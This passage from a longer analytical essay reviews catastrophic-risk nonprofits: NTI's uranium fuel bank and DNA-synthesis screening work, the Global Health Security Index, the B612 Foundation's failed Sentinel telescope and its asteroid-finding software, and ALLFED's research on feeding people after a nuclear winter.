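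The bank opened in August 2017 at a metal plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, in eastern Kazakhstan. The first uranium arrived in October 2019, 13 years after the pledge, and a second delivery that December completed the stock. According to The Astana Times' *IAEA purchases low-enriched uranium for LEU Bank in Kazakhstan*, the $150 million should cover 20 years of operation. A third of that money came through NTI, although the article attributes all of it to IAEA member states.

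A matched pledge like Buffett's deals with part of the public-good problem. NTI owed nothing until the governments' total reached $100 million, so Kuwait's $10 million, which completed that total, released $50 million, five times its own contribution. The condition also protected Buffett from paying for a bank that no government wanted. It did less to attract the first contributors, who had to trust that others would follow.

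Matching also makes it easy to exaggerate a donor's effect. NTI can say that each of its dollars brought in two more, but that is true only of money that governments would not otherwise have spent on the bank. Similarly, if Buffett would have given his $50 million anyway, the matching condition drew no extra money from him. Every contributor can claim to have made the bank possible, and if each takes credit for the full $150 million, the claims add up to many times what the bank cost.

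The bank can hold up to 90 tonnes of uranium, enough to power a large city for three years, according to Protothema's *EU hails inauguration of international uranium bank in Kazakhstan* (2017). NTI describes the planned stock as three reloads for a 1,000-megawatt reactor. A country with ten such reactors would use that up in about four months. The bank could therefore help a country with one or two reactors through a dispute, but it could not replace a major supplier.

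It is unclear whether any state has drawn on the bank. Even unused, it could succeed if a government decided against building an enrichment plant because the fuel was there if needed, but no government is known to have done so. Governments already had some reassurance from the United States, Russia and Britain, which have their own schemes for guaranteeing fuel, as World Nuclear News noted in *IAEA and Kazakhstan agree to create nuclear fuel bank*. No single country controls the IAEA's bank, which should matter to a government that distrusts all three.

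A guaranteed supply can reassure a government that really fears being cut off, but it offers nothing to one that wants the option of building a bomb. It may still help other countries tell the two apart, because a government that could rely on the bank but insists on enriching uranium itself needs a better explanation than fear of being cut off.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can order DNA from a company instead of extracting it from living things. They send a sequence, and the company makes the DNA chemically and posts it to them. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus this way, which showed that the same service could help somebody produce a dangerous germ. Companies began to develop software to screen orders a few years later (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*).

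To screen an order, the company compares the sequence with a database of known pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. If the comparison raises a concern, staff look into the customer, the institution and the purpose of the work before deciding whether to make the DNA. A company can't simply reject every order the software flags, because many come from researchers who have legitimate reasons to study dangerous viruses, such as developing vaccines.

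Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away. In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, writing as the head of a company that screens, complains that competitors who don't may win the order.

An invented example shows how this can undo a voluntary system. Two companies share 1,000 orders equally. Each earns $20 per order after paying $5 for screening, so each makes $10,000. One of them stops screening, cuts its price by $3 and attracts 200 of the other's orders. It now earns $22 on each of 700 orders, or $15,400, while the company that still screens makes $6,000. The second company then stops screening too, and competition brings the price to $5 below its original level. Each company makes $10,000 again, but neither screens its orders.

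Neither company in this example would lose anything if the law made both screen, which helps explain why many real companies have asked for regulation. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), which draws on interviews with DNA companies and scientists, reports that many in the industry favour a mandate and already screen voluntarily. A less flattering explanation is that large companies can absorb the cost of a new rule more easily than small ones, so a mandate might protect them from competition. Melissa Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage, among the problems lawmakers have to consider.

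NTI made screening cheaper. With the World Economic Forum, it gathered experts from companies, universities and governments to design the Common Mechanism, a free screening tool with guidelines for checking customers. In February 2024 it launched the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent organisation in Geneva, which took over the tool as its first major project (NTI, 2024). NTI has not explained the move in much detail, but a DNA company in Asia or Europe may well find it easier to accept a standard from an international body than from an American charity with close connections to Washington. The IAEA's ownership of the fuel bank has the same advantage.

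AEI credits cheap tools with helping screening to spread, and names the Common Mechanism as one of three free ones. This is some evidence that the project was useful, but companies would have had other free software without NTI, and the industry began its own screening long before the Common Mechanism. A free tool lowers the cost of screening, but someone still has to investigate the flagged orders. Until the law requires screening, a company can save that money by not screening.

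### What the law requires in 2026

Neither the United States, Britain nor the European Union yet has a law in force that makes every DNA company screen its orders.

| | Rules so far | Who must follow them | What may come next |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Conditions on federal research money since 2024; a stricter version takes full effect in October 2027 | Researchers with federal life-science funding, and companies that want to sell to them | Two bills in Congress |
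| United Kingdom | Guidance since 2024 | Nobody | Ministers are considering a legal duty |
| European Union | No EU-wide duty in force | Nobody | The Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 |

The Biden administration introduced the American conditions in April 2024. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them, and the White House published the new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan describe it in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Researchers with federal money will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it in a laboratory, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software that a federal standards agency has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Someone who breaks the rules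 can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

Severance and Jordan praise most of this but object that it leaves out privately funded laboratories and their suppliers. A company that also sells to laboratories the policy covers may decide to screen everyone, since running two systems is inconvenient, but one that sells only to private customers has no such reason. A later administration could also revise the policy without asking Congress.

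NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills into one law that covers every supplier. The Senate bill, which Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the commerce secretary to require companies to screen orders and customers. Gammack supports it, and in June a group of scientists, technologists and former White House officials used GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) to call for mandatory screening. But bills that have not passed lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027, and NTI is aiming for a law early in that Congress.

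British ministers were considering new legislation in August 2026, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. One option would require DNA companies to verify that their customers are legitimate and to report worrying requests, which would go beyond the voluntary guidance that followed *Future Proof*. The EU's proposed Biotech Act includes biosecurity safeguards, but full negotiations had not begun by mid-2026, according to Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap*.

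One country's law has limited reach because customers can order from abroad. Hopkins thinks American rules could still spread, since foreign companies would have to meet them to sell in the United States. That effect should be stronger with a law that covers the whole market than with one that covers only federally funded buyers.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, Joshua Monrad and colleagues (2026) set targets for 2030 that would let outsiders judge whether all this is working. They want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. They also want DNA to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy, which matters because strict rules could slow the research that protects people from epidemics.

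### The index that ranked the United States first

NTI also tries to influence governments by comparing them. Its Global Health Security Index, produced with researchers at Johns Hopkins University, scores 195 countries on how well they can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. Publishing a ranking is a cheap form of advocacy. Health officials can cite a poor score when asking their finance ministry for money, and governments dislike ranking below their neighbours.

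The index's first edition, published in 2019, ranked the United States first. COVID-19 arrived within months, and the heavy American death toll made that ranking look badly wrong. Several early analyses found that countries with higher scores reported more cases and deaths than those with lower scores. Stoto and colleagues (2023) cite six publications suggesting that preparedness scores, including two sets from the World Health Organization, had not predicted how countries would do.

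*Explaining covid-19 performance*, an article in the medical journal *BMJ*, criticises the index more carefully. The index correctly rated the world as badly prepared, but it did not predict which countries would cope. The article names ten factors behind this failure, including too little attention to politics, economic conditions and the role of civil society. A country can have excellent laboratories and still do badly if its leaders ignore them or its citizens don't trust official advice.

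Other researchers thought much of the problem was in the death figures. Countries with good health systems record more of their COVID-19 deaths, so they look worse than countries that miss most of theirs. They also tend to have older populations, and the disease was far more dangerous to old people. Both effects make high-scoring countries appear to have failed.

In an invented case, two countries have 10 million people each. With an average response to the epidemic, 1 per cent of people over 65 and 0.05 per cent of everyone else would die.

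| | Older country | Younger country |
|---|---|---|
| People over 65 | 2,000,000 | 400,000 |
| Deaths expected with an average response | 24,000 | 8,800 |
| Deaths that occurred | 18,000 | 13,200 |
| Deaths that officials recorded | 18,000 | 4,400 |
| Actual deaths divided by expected deaths | 0.75 | 1.5 |

The older country had 25% fewer deaths than its age structure would predict and the younger country had 50% more, although the older country did four times as badly by the official figures.

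When researchers adjusted for under-reporting and age across 183 countries, the relationship reversed, and better-prepared countries tended to have fewer deaths. Separate work found the same for non-island countries. The results for islands were different, probably because some kept the virus out by closing their borders, which the index did not measure well.

The adjusted results are more convincing than the early ones, because differences in raw death counts between countries such as Japan and Niger reflect population age and record-keeping more than preparedness. But where records are poor, researchers have to estimate deaths with a model, and the estimate depends on the model's assumptions. High-scoring countries are also mostly rich, so some of the benefit may come from wealth rather than from the preparations the index measures.

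An index that is right on average can still be badly wrong about one country. The GHS Index ranked the United States first, but even after the adjustment, the American response was not the best in the world. The index team reviewed the 2019 edition for gaps and, in its own research, drew attention to political and governance factors, much as the *BMJ* critics had.

Adding those factors might make the index a better forecast, but not necessarily a better tool for advocacy. A health minister can ask for money to build a laboratory and have it working in a few years, but has no comparable way to build public trust. The studies of COVID-19 examined whether the index predicts deaths, so they don't show whether it has led any government to prepare better. The index gives the United States little to aim for, because the country still came first in the 2021 edition, with 75.9 points out of 100 against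 a world average of 38.9.

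## The B612 Foundation and its private asteroid telescope

The B612 Foundation is a small Californian non-profit that works to protect the Earth from asteroids. Its founders named it after the hero's home asteroid in *The Little Prince*, and at first they wanted to show that a spacecraft could push an asteroid off course. In 2012 they announced Sentinel, a $450 million space telescope that private donors would fund. The foundation never raised the money, and it now develops software that finds asteroids in old telescope images. NASA has meanwhile deflected an asteroid and is building a telescope much like Sentinel.

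### How often asteroids hit, and how to make one miss

| Diameter | What an impact could do | Average time between impacts | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 metres | Destroy a large city | 500 years | Under 0.2% (2014) |
| 140 metres | Devastate a region | Roughly 20,000 years | About 40% (2026) |
| 1 kilometre | Cause a global disaster | 700,000 years | About 90% (2015) |

The intervals for the smallest and largest sizes come from a 2015 Scientific American article, *Private-Sector Plan to Spot Earth-Threatening Asteroids Struggles to Launch*. In the 1908 Tunguska event, an object about 50 metres wide damaged trees across 2,000 square kilometres of Siberia. The foundation has publicised a much higher rate for such impacts, presenting research at a 2014 event that suggested about one per century.

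Only the asteroids in the last row are clearly a global catastrophic risk. At one impact every 700,000 years, the chance of one in the next century is about 1 in 7,000. Astronomers have found roughly 90 per cent of these asteroids and none of those is due to hit the Earth any time soon, so the remaining chance is nearer 1 in 70,000. They achieved that reduction without moving any asteroids. In its assessment for Congress, RAND did not expect the risk to grow.

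If a survey does find an asteroid on course for the Earth, a small push is enough as long as it comes early. The Earth's radius is 6,371 kilometres, and ten years is about 316 million seconds. An asteroid that drifts sideways by one Earth radius in that time needs a change in speed of only

6,371,000 m / 316,000,000 s ≈ 0.02 m/s

or 2 centimetres per second. Pushing along the direction of travel works even better, because it changes how long the asteroid takes to go around the Sun. On a nearly circular orbit, raising the speed by one part in a million makes the orbit two parts in a million wider and each lap three parts in a million longer. The asteroid falls further behind schedule on every lap, and after a time *t* it is about 3 × Δ*v* × *t* from where it would have been, where Δ*v* is the change in speed. The push needed is therefore

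Δ*v* ≈ 6,371,000 m / (3 × 316,000,000 s) ≈ 0.007 m/s

or 7 millimetres per second. With one year's warning it would be 7 centimetres per second, ten times as much. A real mission would aim for a larger margin, since the Earth's gravity pulls in objects that would otherwise just miss and most dangerous asteroids have stretched orbits.

### NASA's orders from Congress

In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets that come within about 45 million kilometres of the Earth's orbit. NASA had previously concentrated on those wider than a kilometre. In 2007 it replied that Congress had not approved enough money for the larger search, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Asteroid Watch*.

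NASA also estimated that telescopes on the ground would find 83 per cent of the objects by the deadline. An infrared telescope with a half-metre mirror, in an orbit like that of Venus, could find 89 per cent by itself if it was launched by 2013. Nobody launched one, and the estimate for ground telescopes was far too optimistic. By 2026 astronomers had found only about 40 per cent, according to VICE's *How Scientists Found Thousands of Asteroids Hiding in Plain Sight*. A common estimate is that there are about 25,000 such objects, which would leave some 15,000 undiscovered.

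Todd (2026), in *Scientists have found 40,000 asteroids that could hit Earth*, reported that astronomers had catalogued the 40,000th near-Earth asteroid. This total is a poor measure of how close NASA is to the goal because it includes a great many asteroids under 140 metres.

### From deflection to detection

The B612 Foundation grew out of an October 2001 workshop on deflecting asteroids, which the astrophysicist Piet Hut and the astronaut Ed Lu organised at a NASA centre in Houston. A year later they founded B612 with the Apollo 9 astronaut Rusty Schweickart and the planetary scientist Clark Chapman. Their first goal was to change an asteroid's orbit noticeably and in a controlled way.

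One method they studied was the gravity tractor, a spacecraft that hovers beside an asteroid and tows it by gravity alone. A 20-tonne spacecraft hovering 200 metres from the asteroid's centre would change the asteroid's speed by only about 1 millimetre per second each year, so the 7 millimetres per second in the example above would take about seven years. The method is gentle and predictable, but it only works with long warning.

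The founders worried most about Apophis, an asteroid 325 metres wide that seemed to have a small chance of hitting the Earth in 2036. In 2005 they asked NASA to study its orbit more closely. Better tracking later all but ruled out the collision, so there was no need for a mission to deflect the asteroid.

Schweickart explained the foundation's change of direction in *A private effort to watch the skies*, a 2012 article in The Space Review. He said the priority had to be the 99 per cent of asteroids that nobody had found, and that existing telescopes were reaching their limits. Government budgets were also tight, and he thought a private mission would be faster and cheaper.

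### The plan for Sentinel

Sentinel would have used the design NASA had assessed, with a half-metre infrared telescope orbiting the Sun at about the distance of Venus. Telescopes on the ground can't search the daytime sky, so they miss asteroids that approach from the direction of the Sun. Sentinel would have looked outwards with the Sun behind it. Infrared also helps because a dark asteroid reflects little light but still gives off heat. The foundation expected the telescope to scan half the sky every 26 days and find half a million near-Earth objects in five and a half years.

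Ball Aerospace, which had built several NASA spacecraft, was to build the telescope. In 2012, NASA signed an agreement with the foundation, promising technical advice and the use of its antennas for receiving data. In return, the foundation would send its observations to the Minor Planet Center, the international clearinghouse that confirms asteroid discoveries. Neither would pay the other, though Scientific American's *NASA Drops Partnership with Private Asteroid Hunt* put the value of NASA's help at roughly $30 million.

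Lu compared the fundraising to that of museums and concert halls. He would not name a price at the project's launch, but said the whole mission would cost significantly less than the $500 million museum building he was sitting in. Three years earlier, a similar Ball design had been estimated at $600 million. The foundation later settled on $450 million, which it planned to raise at $30 million to $40 million a year.

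The foundation's agreement with NASA gave December 2016 as the telescope's launch date, but within weeks of signing it, the foundation was telling reporters that the launch would be in 2017 or 2018.

### What the foundation raised

According to tax filings that SpaceNews examined, the foundation's total revenue was about $1.2 million in 2012 and $1.6 million in 2013. Together, that was about 0.6 per cent of Sentinel's price. The foundation spent more than $1.5 million in 2013 on salaries, consultants and other costs.

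SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Terminates Space Act Agreement with B612 Foundation for Sentinel Spacecraft* lists three milestones, all of which the foundation missed. Ball was supposed to start work under contract in November 2012, and design reviews were due in October 2013 and October 2014. In August 2015, NASA gave formal notice that it was ending the agreement, saying that it could no longer afford to reserve funds for the project. NASA estimated that it had spent about $200,000 and 500 hours of staff time.

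The foundation was also trying to raise public interest. Schweickart and the foundation's president, Danica Remy, co-founded Asteroid Day with the filmmaker Grigorij Richters and Brian May, the astrophysicist and Queen guitarist. The first Asteroid Day was on 30 June 2015, the anniversary of the Tunguska event, and the United Nations now recognises the date. There were 600 events worldwide in 2024, twice as many as the year before, according to the *Asteroid Institute Annual Progress Report 2024* (2024). This shows that people are interested in the subject, but Asteroid Day did not raise the money for Sentinel.

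Lu vowed to carry on without NASA, but by June 2017 the foundation had given up on the telescope. He told Foust (2017), in *B612 Studying Smallsat Missions to Search for Near Earth Objects*, that he was now fairly confident that the future Rubin Observatory in Chile and NASA's proposed NEOCam infrared telescope would find the larger asteroids. He said the real gap was in finding the far more numerous asteroids under 140 metres, which he hoped to look for with five to ten small satellites.

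Lu's reasoning was sound for Rubin, which was under construction, but weaker for NEOCam, because NASA had paid only for further study. The foundation probably would not have dropped Sentinel if donors had been paying for it. The new target was also less relevant to global catastrophic risk, since an asteroid of 20 to 40 metres might damage a city but could not threaten civilisation. The foundation's 2024 progress report doesn't mention the satellites.

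### Finding asteroids in old images

The lasting result of the 2017 change of plan was the Asteroid Institute, the foundation's research programme. It funds young researchers at the University of Washington and runs a computing platform called ADAM. Its main tool for discovering asteroids is a program called THOR.

To find an asteroid, astronomers usually photograph the same patch of sky several times in one night and look for a dot that moves. Most telescopes don't observe that way, so their archives contain many asteroids that nobody has noticed. The program THOR starts from a guessed orbit and works out where an object on it would have appeared in each image. It then measures the position of every recorded dot relative to that moving point. An asteroid on a similar orbit will seem to drift slowly in almost a straight line, so THOR looks for dots that line up and checks whether a single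 orbit around the Sun fits them all. It then repeats the search with other guessed orbits. About five sightings within 30 days are enough to find an asteroid this way.

Joachim Moeyens, Mario Jurić and their colleagues introduced the method in *THOR* (2021). They tested it on two weeks of images from a sky survey, where it recovered 97.2 per cent of the 21,542 known objects with at least five sightings, about twice as many as one standard program found. They recommended it for objects in the main asteroid belt, between Mars and Jupiter, and for objects beyond Neptune, but the dangerous asteroids are in neither region.

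The Minor Planet Center confirmed the first 104 discoveries in 2022, according to the B612 Foundation's *Asteroid Institute Uses Revolutionary Cloud-Based Astrodynamics Platform to Discover and Track Asteroids* (2022). Two years later, the foundation and Google announced that they had run THOR on 1.7 billion points of light from an archive of American telescope images and found 27,500 "high-confidence" candidates. The run used 8.5 million processor-hours, or nearly 12,000 processors working non-stop for a month.

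Only about 150 of the candidates were near-Earth asteroids, and the B612 Foundation's *THOR on ADAM Fact Sheet* (2024) says these were unconfirmed. Volunteers, including high school students, were checking images by hand, which the foundation's *Asteroid Institute and Google Cloud Identify 27,500 New Asteroids* (2024) calls a major bottleneck. The Minor Planet Center had not yet received the observations when Space.com covered the announcement in *AI discovers over 27,000 overlooked asteroids in old telescope images*.

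The foundation nevertheless made a stronger claim in its 2024 progress report, which describes the candidates as discoveries and says they outnumber everything that all the world's telescopes found in the previous year. The fact sheet puts the worldwide total at between 28,000 and 48,000 in each of the previous four years, so 27,500 would be slightly below even the lowest of those totals. It is unclear how many of the candidates the Minor Planet Center has accepted since. *Linking Outer Solar System Objects in Archival DECam Imaging* (2026), a later search of the same archive, still cites the press release for the claim, and the last confirmed count the foundation announced seems to be the 104 from 2022.

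Other astronomers use the platform, which opened to the public in 2025. The B612 Foundation's *2025 Year in Review Progress Briefing* (2025) mentions that users have studied 2024 YR4, an asteroid that briefly seemed to have about a 3 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 when astronomers assessed it in early 2025. One of ADAM's tools takes a known orbit and searches archives for earlier sightings, which make the orbit more precise. *2026 ED138* (2026), a paper on a large object beyond Neptune, describes one such search. The tool checked 3,292 images and returned 57 possible sightings. Astronomers followed up 28 of them, all from one camera, and 11 passed inspection. The 17 that failed all came from a single night. The tool's results needed checking, but they were useful, because the 11 good sightings extended the object's record back to 2016.

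All this is much cheaper than a spacecraft. In 2024 the foundation wanted to raise $15 million over five years for ADAM. It also awards the Schweickart Prize for student proposals on planetary defence, which came with $10,000 in 2024. The foundation awarded the prize for the third time in June 2026 (B612 Foundation, 2026).

### What governments did meanwhile

NASA achieved the foundation's original aim in September 2022. Its DART spacecraft, which weighed just under 600 kilograms, crashed at about 6 kilometres per second into Dimorphos, an asteroid roughly 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Dimorphos had taken almost 12 hours to orbit Didymos, and the collision shortened this by 33 minutes. Debris flying off the surface probably made the push more than three times as strong as the impact alone.

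The speed of Dimorphos changed by about 2.7 millimetres per second. By the formula above, the same push on a lone asteroid of that size would move it by

3 × 0.0027 m/s × 316,000,000 s ≈ 2,600 km

in ten years, or about 40 per cent of the Earth's radius. Moving it by a full radius would take three such spacecraft, or one with 25 years' warning. DART showed that deflection works, and it also strengthened the case for finding asteroids early.

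NEOCam has become NEO Surveyor, a NASA infrared telescope with a mirror about the same size as Sentinel's. It will observe from a point between the Earth and the Sun rather than from near Venus. In 2022 NASA set a development budget of $1.2 billion and committed to launching by June 2028, but it has been working towards September 2027. The agency hopes to reach the 90 per cent goal within ten years of launch, about 17 years after Congress's deadline.

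The National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy jointly fund the Rubin Observatory, according to AURA, the university consortium that helps run it. Astronomers have already found more than 11,000 new asteroids in preliminary images from about six weeks of observing, and the Minor Planet Center has confirmed them, the University of Washington (2026) announced in April. Only 33 of them are near-Earth objects. Early in its ten-year survey, Rubin may find around 11,000 asteroids every two or three nights, according to Discover Magazine's *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Recently Spotted Around 11,000 Asteroids* (2026).

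The foundation has a small part in this. It has supported Rubin's asteroid researchers with workshops and fellowships, and Jurić, who helped create THOR, leads the observatory's solar system science. Software like THOR could also remove the need to photograph each patch of sky twice in a night. Željko Ivezić, who directed Rubin's construction, thought this could benefit some research as much as a second Rubin Observatory would.

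### Private money and the public telescope

Sentinel's failure might mean that a charity can't pay for infrastructure on this scale. Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at MIT, said in 2015 that the problem was too big for anyone but a space agency. Another private project had already run into similar trouble: the Allen Telescope Array, a radio observatory in California that got much of its early money from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, had 42 of its planned 350 dishes in 2012. NEO Surveyor's larger budget also suggests that the $450 million the foundation sought was too little. Inflation and differences in design explain part of the gap, but the foundation might well have run out of money even if it had raised the full amount.

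Still, rich donors paid for some of the major observatories on the ground, including Lick, Yerkes and Keck. Those donors got their names on buildings that people can visit, which a telescope near Venus can't offer. A donor could also reasonably wonder why anyone should pay for work that Congress had already ordered NASA to do. The foundation had neither a very large donor nor a promise from governments to cover the rest, whereas the nuclear fuel bank, which also started with private money, had both. So the evidence supports the narrower conclusion that donations alone are unlikely to pay for a large space mission when no single donor commits a large sum at the start.

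The campaign may have helped to get the public telescope funded, although NASA did not get the idea from Sentinel, since NEOCam dates from 2006. Lu testified before Congress in 2013, and NASA's yearly budget for near-Earth objects rose from an average of about $4 million in 2002–2010 to $20.5 million in 2012 and $40.5 million in 2014. But the 2012 budget year began eight months before the foundation announced Sentinel. The second increase followed the explosion of a 20-metre asteroid over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013, which injured about 1,500 people and drew more attention to the danger than a charity could.

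Some scientists thought the campaign did harm. Mark Sykes, a member of the NEOCam team, said "the promise of something for free" was keeping NASA from making the investment itself. He had an interest in saying so, but officials did use Sentinel to explain what the government was doing. When Congress pressed NASA's head, Charles Bolden, about asteroids in 2013, he said of the foundation that "they are doing what we need to do". In January 2015 the agency admitted that it was re-examining its reliance on the private sector.

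However, later events suggest that Sentinel was not the main obstacle. NASA put NEOCam on a shortlist of five in September 2015, weeks after ending its agreement with the foundation, but did not choose it in the final round. It committed to the telescope only in 2019, after a National Academies study had recommended one. If only the promise of a free telescope had held NASA back, the agency would probably have moved sooner. No one at NASA or in Congress seems to have credited the foundation's campaign with the decision either.

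## The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) is a small American non-profit that works out how people could eat if harvests failed around the world. David Denkenberger, a mechanical engineer at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, co-founded it in 2017. While NTI and the B612 Foundation try to prevent disasters, the alliance studies how to keep people alive once one has begun, which puts its work in the last layer of defence, resilience. It proposes foods that need little or no sunlight, such as seaweed, sugar made from wood, and protein from bacteria that live on natural gas. Governments and companies would have to produce them. The alliance has written dozens of studies, but by late 2025 it had not found the money to test its most important crop proposals.

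### From burning cities to failed harvests

Rain washes ordinary smoke out of the air within weeks. Soot from a very large fire can rise into the stratosphere, where there is no rain, and sunlight then heats it and lifts it higher. It spreads around the world and dims the sun for years. Sulphur from large volcanic eruptions has a similar effect, and asteroid impacts can too. After the Tambora eruption of 1815, crops failed as far away as New England.

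Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, cite yearly chances of roughly 1 per cent for nuclear war, 0.01 per cent for a supervolcano and 0.0001 per cent for a large enough impact. The nuclear figure is by far the least certain, but if it is even close, nuclear war accounts for most of the risk the alliance studies.

In 2022 Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and her colleagues estimated how many people would starve after such a war. They assumed an amount of soot for each of six wars. They used a climate model to estimate the resulting sunlight, temperature and rainfall, a crop model to turn these into yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and a third model to estimate the fish catch. They then added up the calories each country would have in the second year, assuming that its food stores had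 run out and international food trade had stopped. In the version below, people eat half of the grain normally fed to livestock.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons and yield | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotonnes | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotonnes | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
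| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotonnes | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first five rows show wars between India and Pakistan, and the last shows a war between Russia and the United States with its allies. The figures in the final column are based on the assumption that each country gives as many people as it can 1,911 kilocalories a day and everyone else nothing. In every row, hunger kills at least nine times as many people as the bombs do, and most of those who starve are far from any explosion.

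If a nuclear war put 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere, the world's cropland would cool by up to 15°C and its main crops would yield about 90 per cent fewer calories in the third and fourth years after the war. The smallest war modelled would cut calorie production by 7 per cent, which would still be a bigger shortfall than any since the UN's records began in 1961.

### What the critics dispute

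A hundred cities have never burned at once, so the amount of soot is estimated by multiplying four guesses: how many cities catch fire, how much there is to burn, what share of it becomes soot, and what share of the soot rises high enough. Errors in the guesses multiply too, so if each of the last three is half as large as Xia's team assumed, the estimate falls from 150 million tonnes to about 19 million (150 / 2³). *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015), which takes the danger very seriously, also names the quantity of smoke and the height it reaches as major uncertainties.

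The best-known challenge came from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues simulated the fires from a war with 100 small weapons and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cool the planet for long. Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, and others replied that the simulated area contained too little fuel to produce a firestorm, while a dense Asian city might contain enough. Smoke from wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 did rise into the stratosphere and stay for months, as Xia's team would expect. These fires confirm the mechanism but give little indication of how much soot a nuclear war would send up, because they put at most 20,000 tonnes into the stratosphere, 1/250 of the amount from the smallest war in the table.

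ALLFED (2025) estimated that a full-scale war between NATO and Russia would produce a median of about 30 million tonnes of soot, a fifth of the worst-case figure in the last row. It expects this soot to cut yields by 35 per cent, and shortages of inputs such as fertiliser to cut them by another 20 per cent. If the two losses multiply, farms would still produce 0.65 × 0.80, or 52 per cent, of a normal harvest. The famine would be terrible, but much less severe than one caused by a 90 per cent loss.

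The assumption about trade matters almost as much as the soot. In Xia's model, an ordinary harvest with no trade already leaves about 5 per cent of the world's people, some 350 million, without enough food. Closed borders therefore explain more of the 255 million in the first row than cold weather does, and the number is below 350 million only because people eat some of the grain normally fed to animals. If the whole world shared its food equally, wasted none at home and ate all the grain it now feeds to animals, there would be enough for everybody even with 47 million tonnes of soot. That sharing is very unlikely, but the same war could leave anywhere from nobody to 2.5 billion people without enough food, so much of the famine would depend on politics.

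Xia's team also did not model shortages of fuel and fertiliser, killing frosts, or the extra ultraviolet light that would reach the ground through a damaged ozone layer, all of which could make harvests smaller than the team estimated. According to *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), the lack of sunlight would do most of the harm to crops in the first several years, and the later effects of ultraviolet light on farming need more research.

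### The foods, one by one

The quickest measure is for people to eat the crops meant for animals. It needs no new technology, and farmers in New England did a version of it after the Tambora eruption, when they sold the livestock they could not feed. Rivers and colleagues assume that countries could divert crops from biofuel after six months and from animal feed after twelve. People would lose little except meat and milk, but the measure helps less in a bigger war, because the feed crops fail too.

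Farmers could also plant cold-tolerant crops in the tropics, which would still be warm enough for them. ALLFED's *Low tech solutions* suggests potatoes, rapeseed, sugar beet, spring wheat and spring barley. People already know how to grow these crops, so how quickly they could be relocated depends on getting seed, fertiliser and tractors to the right places before a planting season. It is less clear how well they would grow in tropical soil under a cold, dim sky. The alliance would like to test this in a growth chamber, for $100,000, and in a field pilot lasting one to two years, for $200,000 to $600,000.

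Seaweed grows in tropical seas without land or fresh water. Florian Jehn and other researchers from the alliance estimated in 2024 that seaweed farms could expand enough within 9 to 14 months to produce the equivalent of 45 per cent of the world's food needs. Much of the harvest would have to be used as animal feed or fuel, because seaweed contains too much iodine for people to live on it. Asian farmers already grow seaweed on a large scale, which makes it one of the better-tested ideas, but nobody has expanded such an industry so fast.

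Greenhouses are familiar too, but the difficulty is the area they would have to cover. Rivers and colleagues assume 190 million hectares of simple greenhouses, about the size of Mexico. Kyle Alvarado and colleagues worked out how to build them from timber, nails and plastic film, and concluded in 2020 that the supply of film would limit how fast they could be built. They estimated the added cost at about $2.30 per kilogram of dry food, enough to more than double the retail price of rice.

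The last two foods come from factories. Paper mills already separate the fibre in wood, and with new equipment they could break it down into sugar. Germany and the Soviet Union both made sugar from wood in the twentieth century, so the chemistry works, but quickly converting the world's paper mills is still only a plan. Sugar also provides energy but no other nutrients.

The bacteria would supply protein. Factories grow them on methane in tanks of water, then dry them into a powder. Companies already sell it, mostly for livestock. In 2022 Juan García Martínez and colleagues calculated that, if builders worked around the clock on new factories, the bacteria could meet 7 to 11 per cent of the world's protein needs by the end of the first year, at $3 to $5 per kilogram. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers an even worse disaster, in which all farming stops,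 and finds these bacteria among the most scalable foods for the United States. With some warning, feeding the country from factories seems feasible. But the paper covers the United States because few countries are better placed, and a nuclear war could destroy the gas pipelines and factories that the plan needs.

### A calorie budget

A person needs about 2,100 kilocalories a day, so 8 billion people need 16.8 trillion. Rivers and colleagues calculated how much of this need each country could meet in its worst month after a war that produced 150 million tonnes of soot. Their results without international trade are below, converted into kilocalories per person.

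| Measure | Adds per person per day | Running total | People fed, out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 315 | 1.2 billion |
| Less waste; biofuel crops and animal feed diverted | 294 | 609 | 2.3 billion |
| Stored food and meat rationed for the coldest years | 168 | 777 | 3.0 billion |
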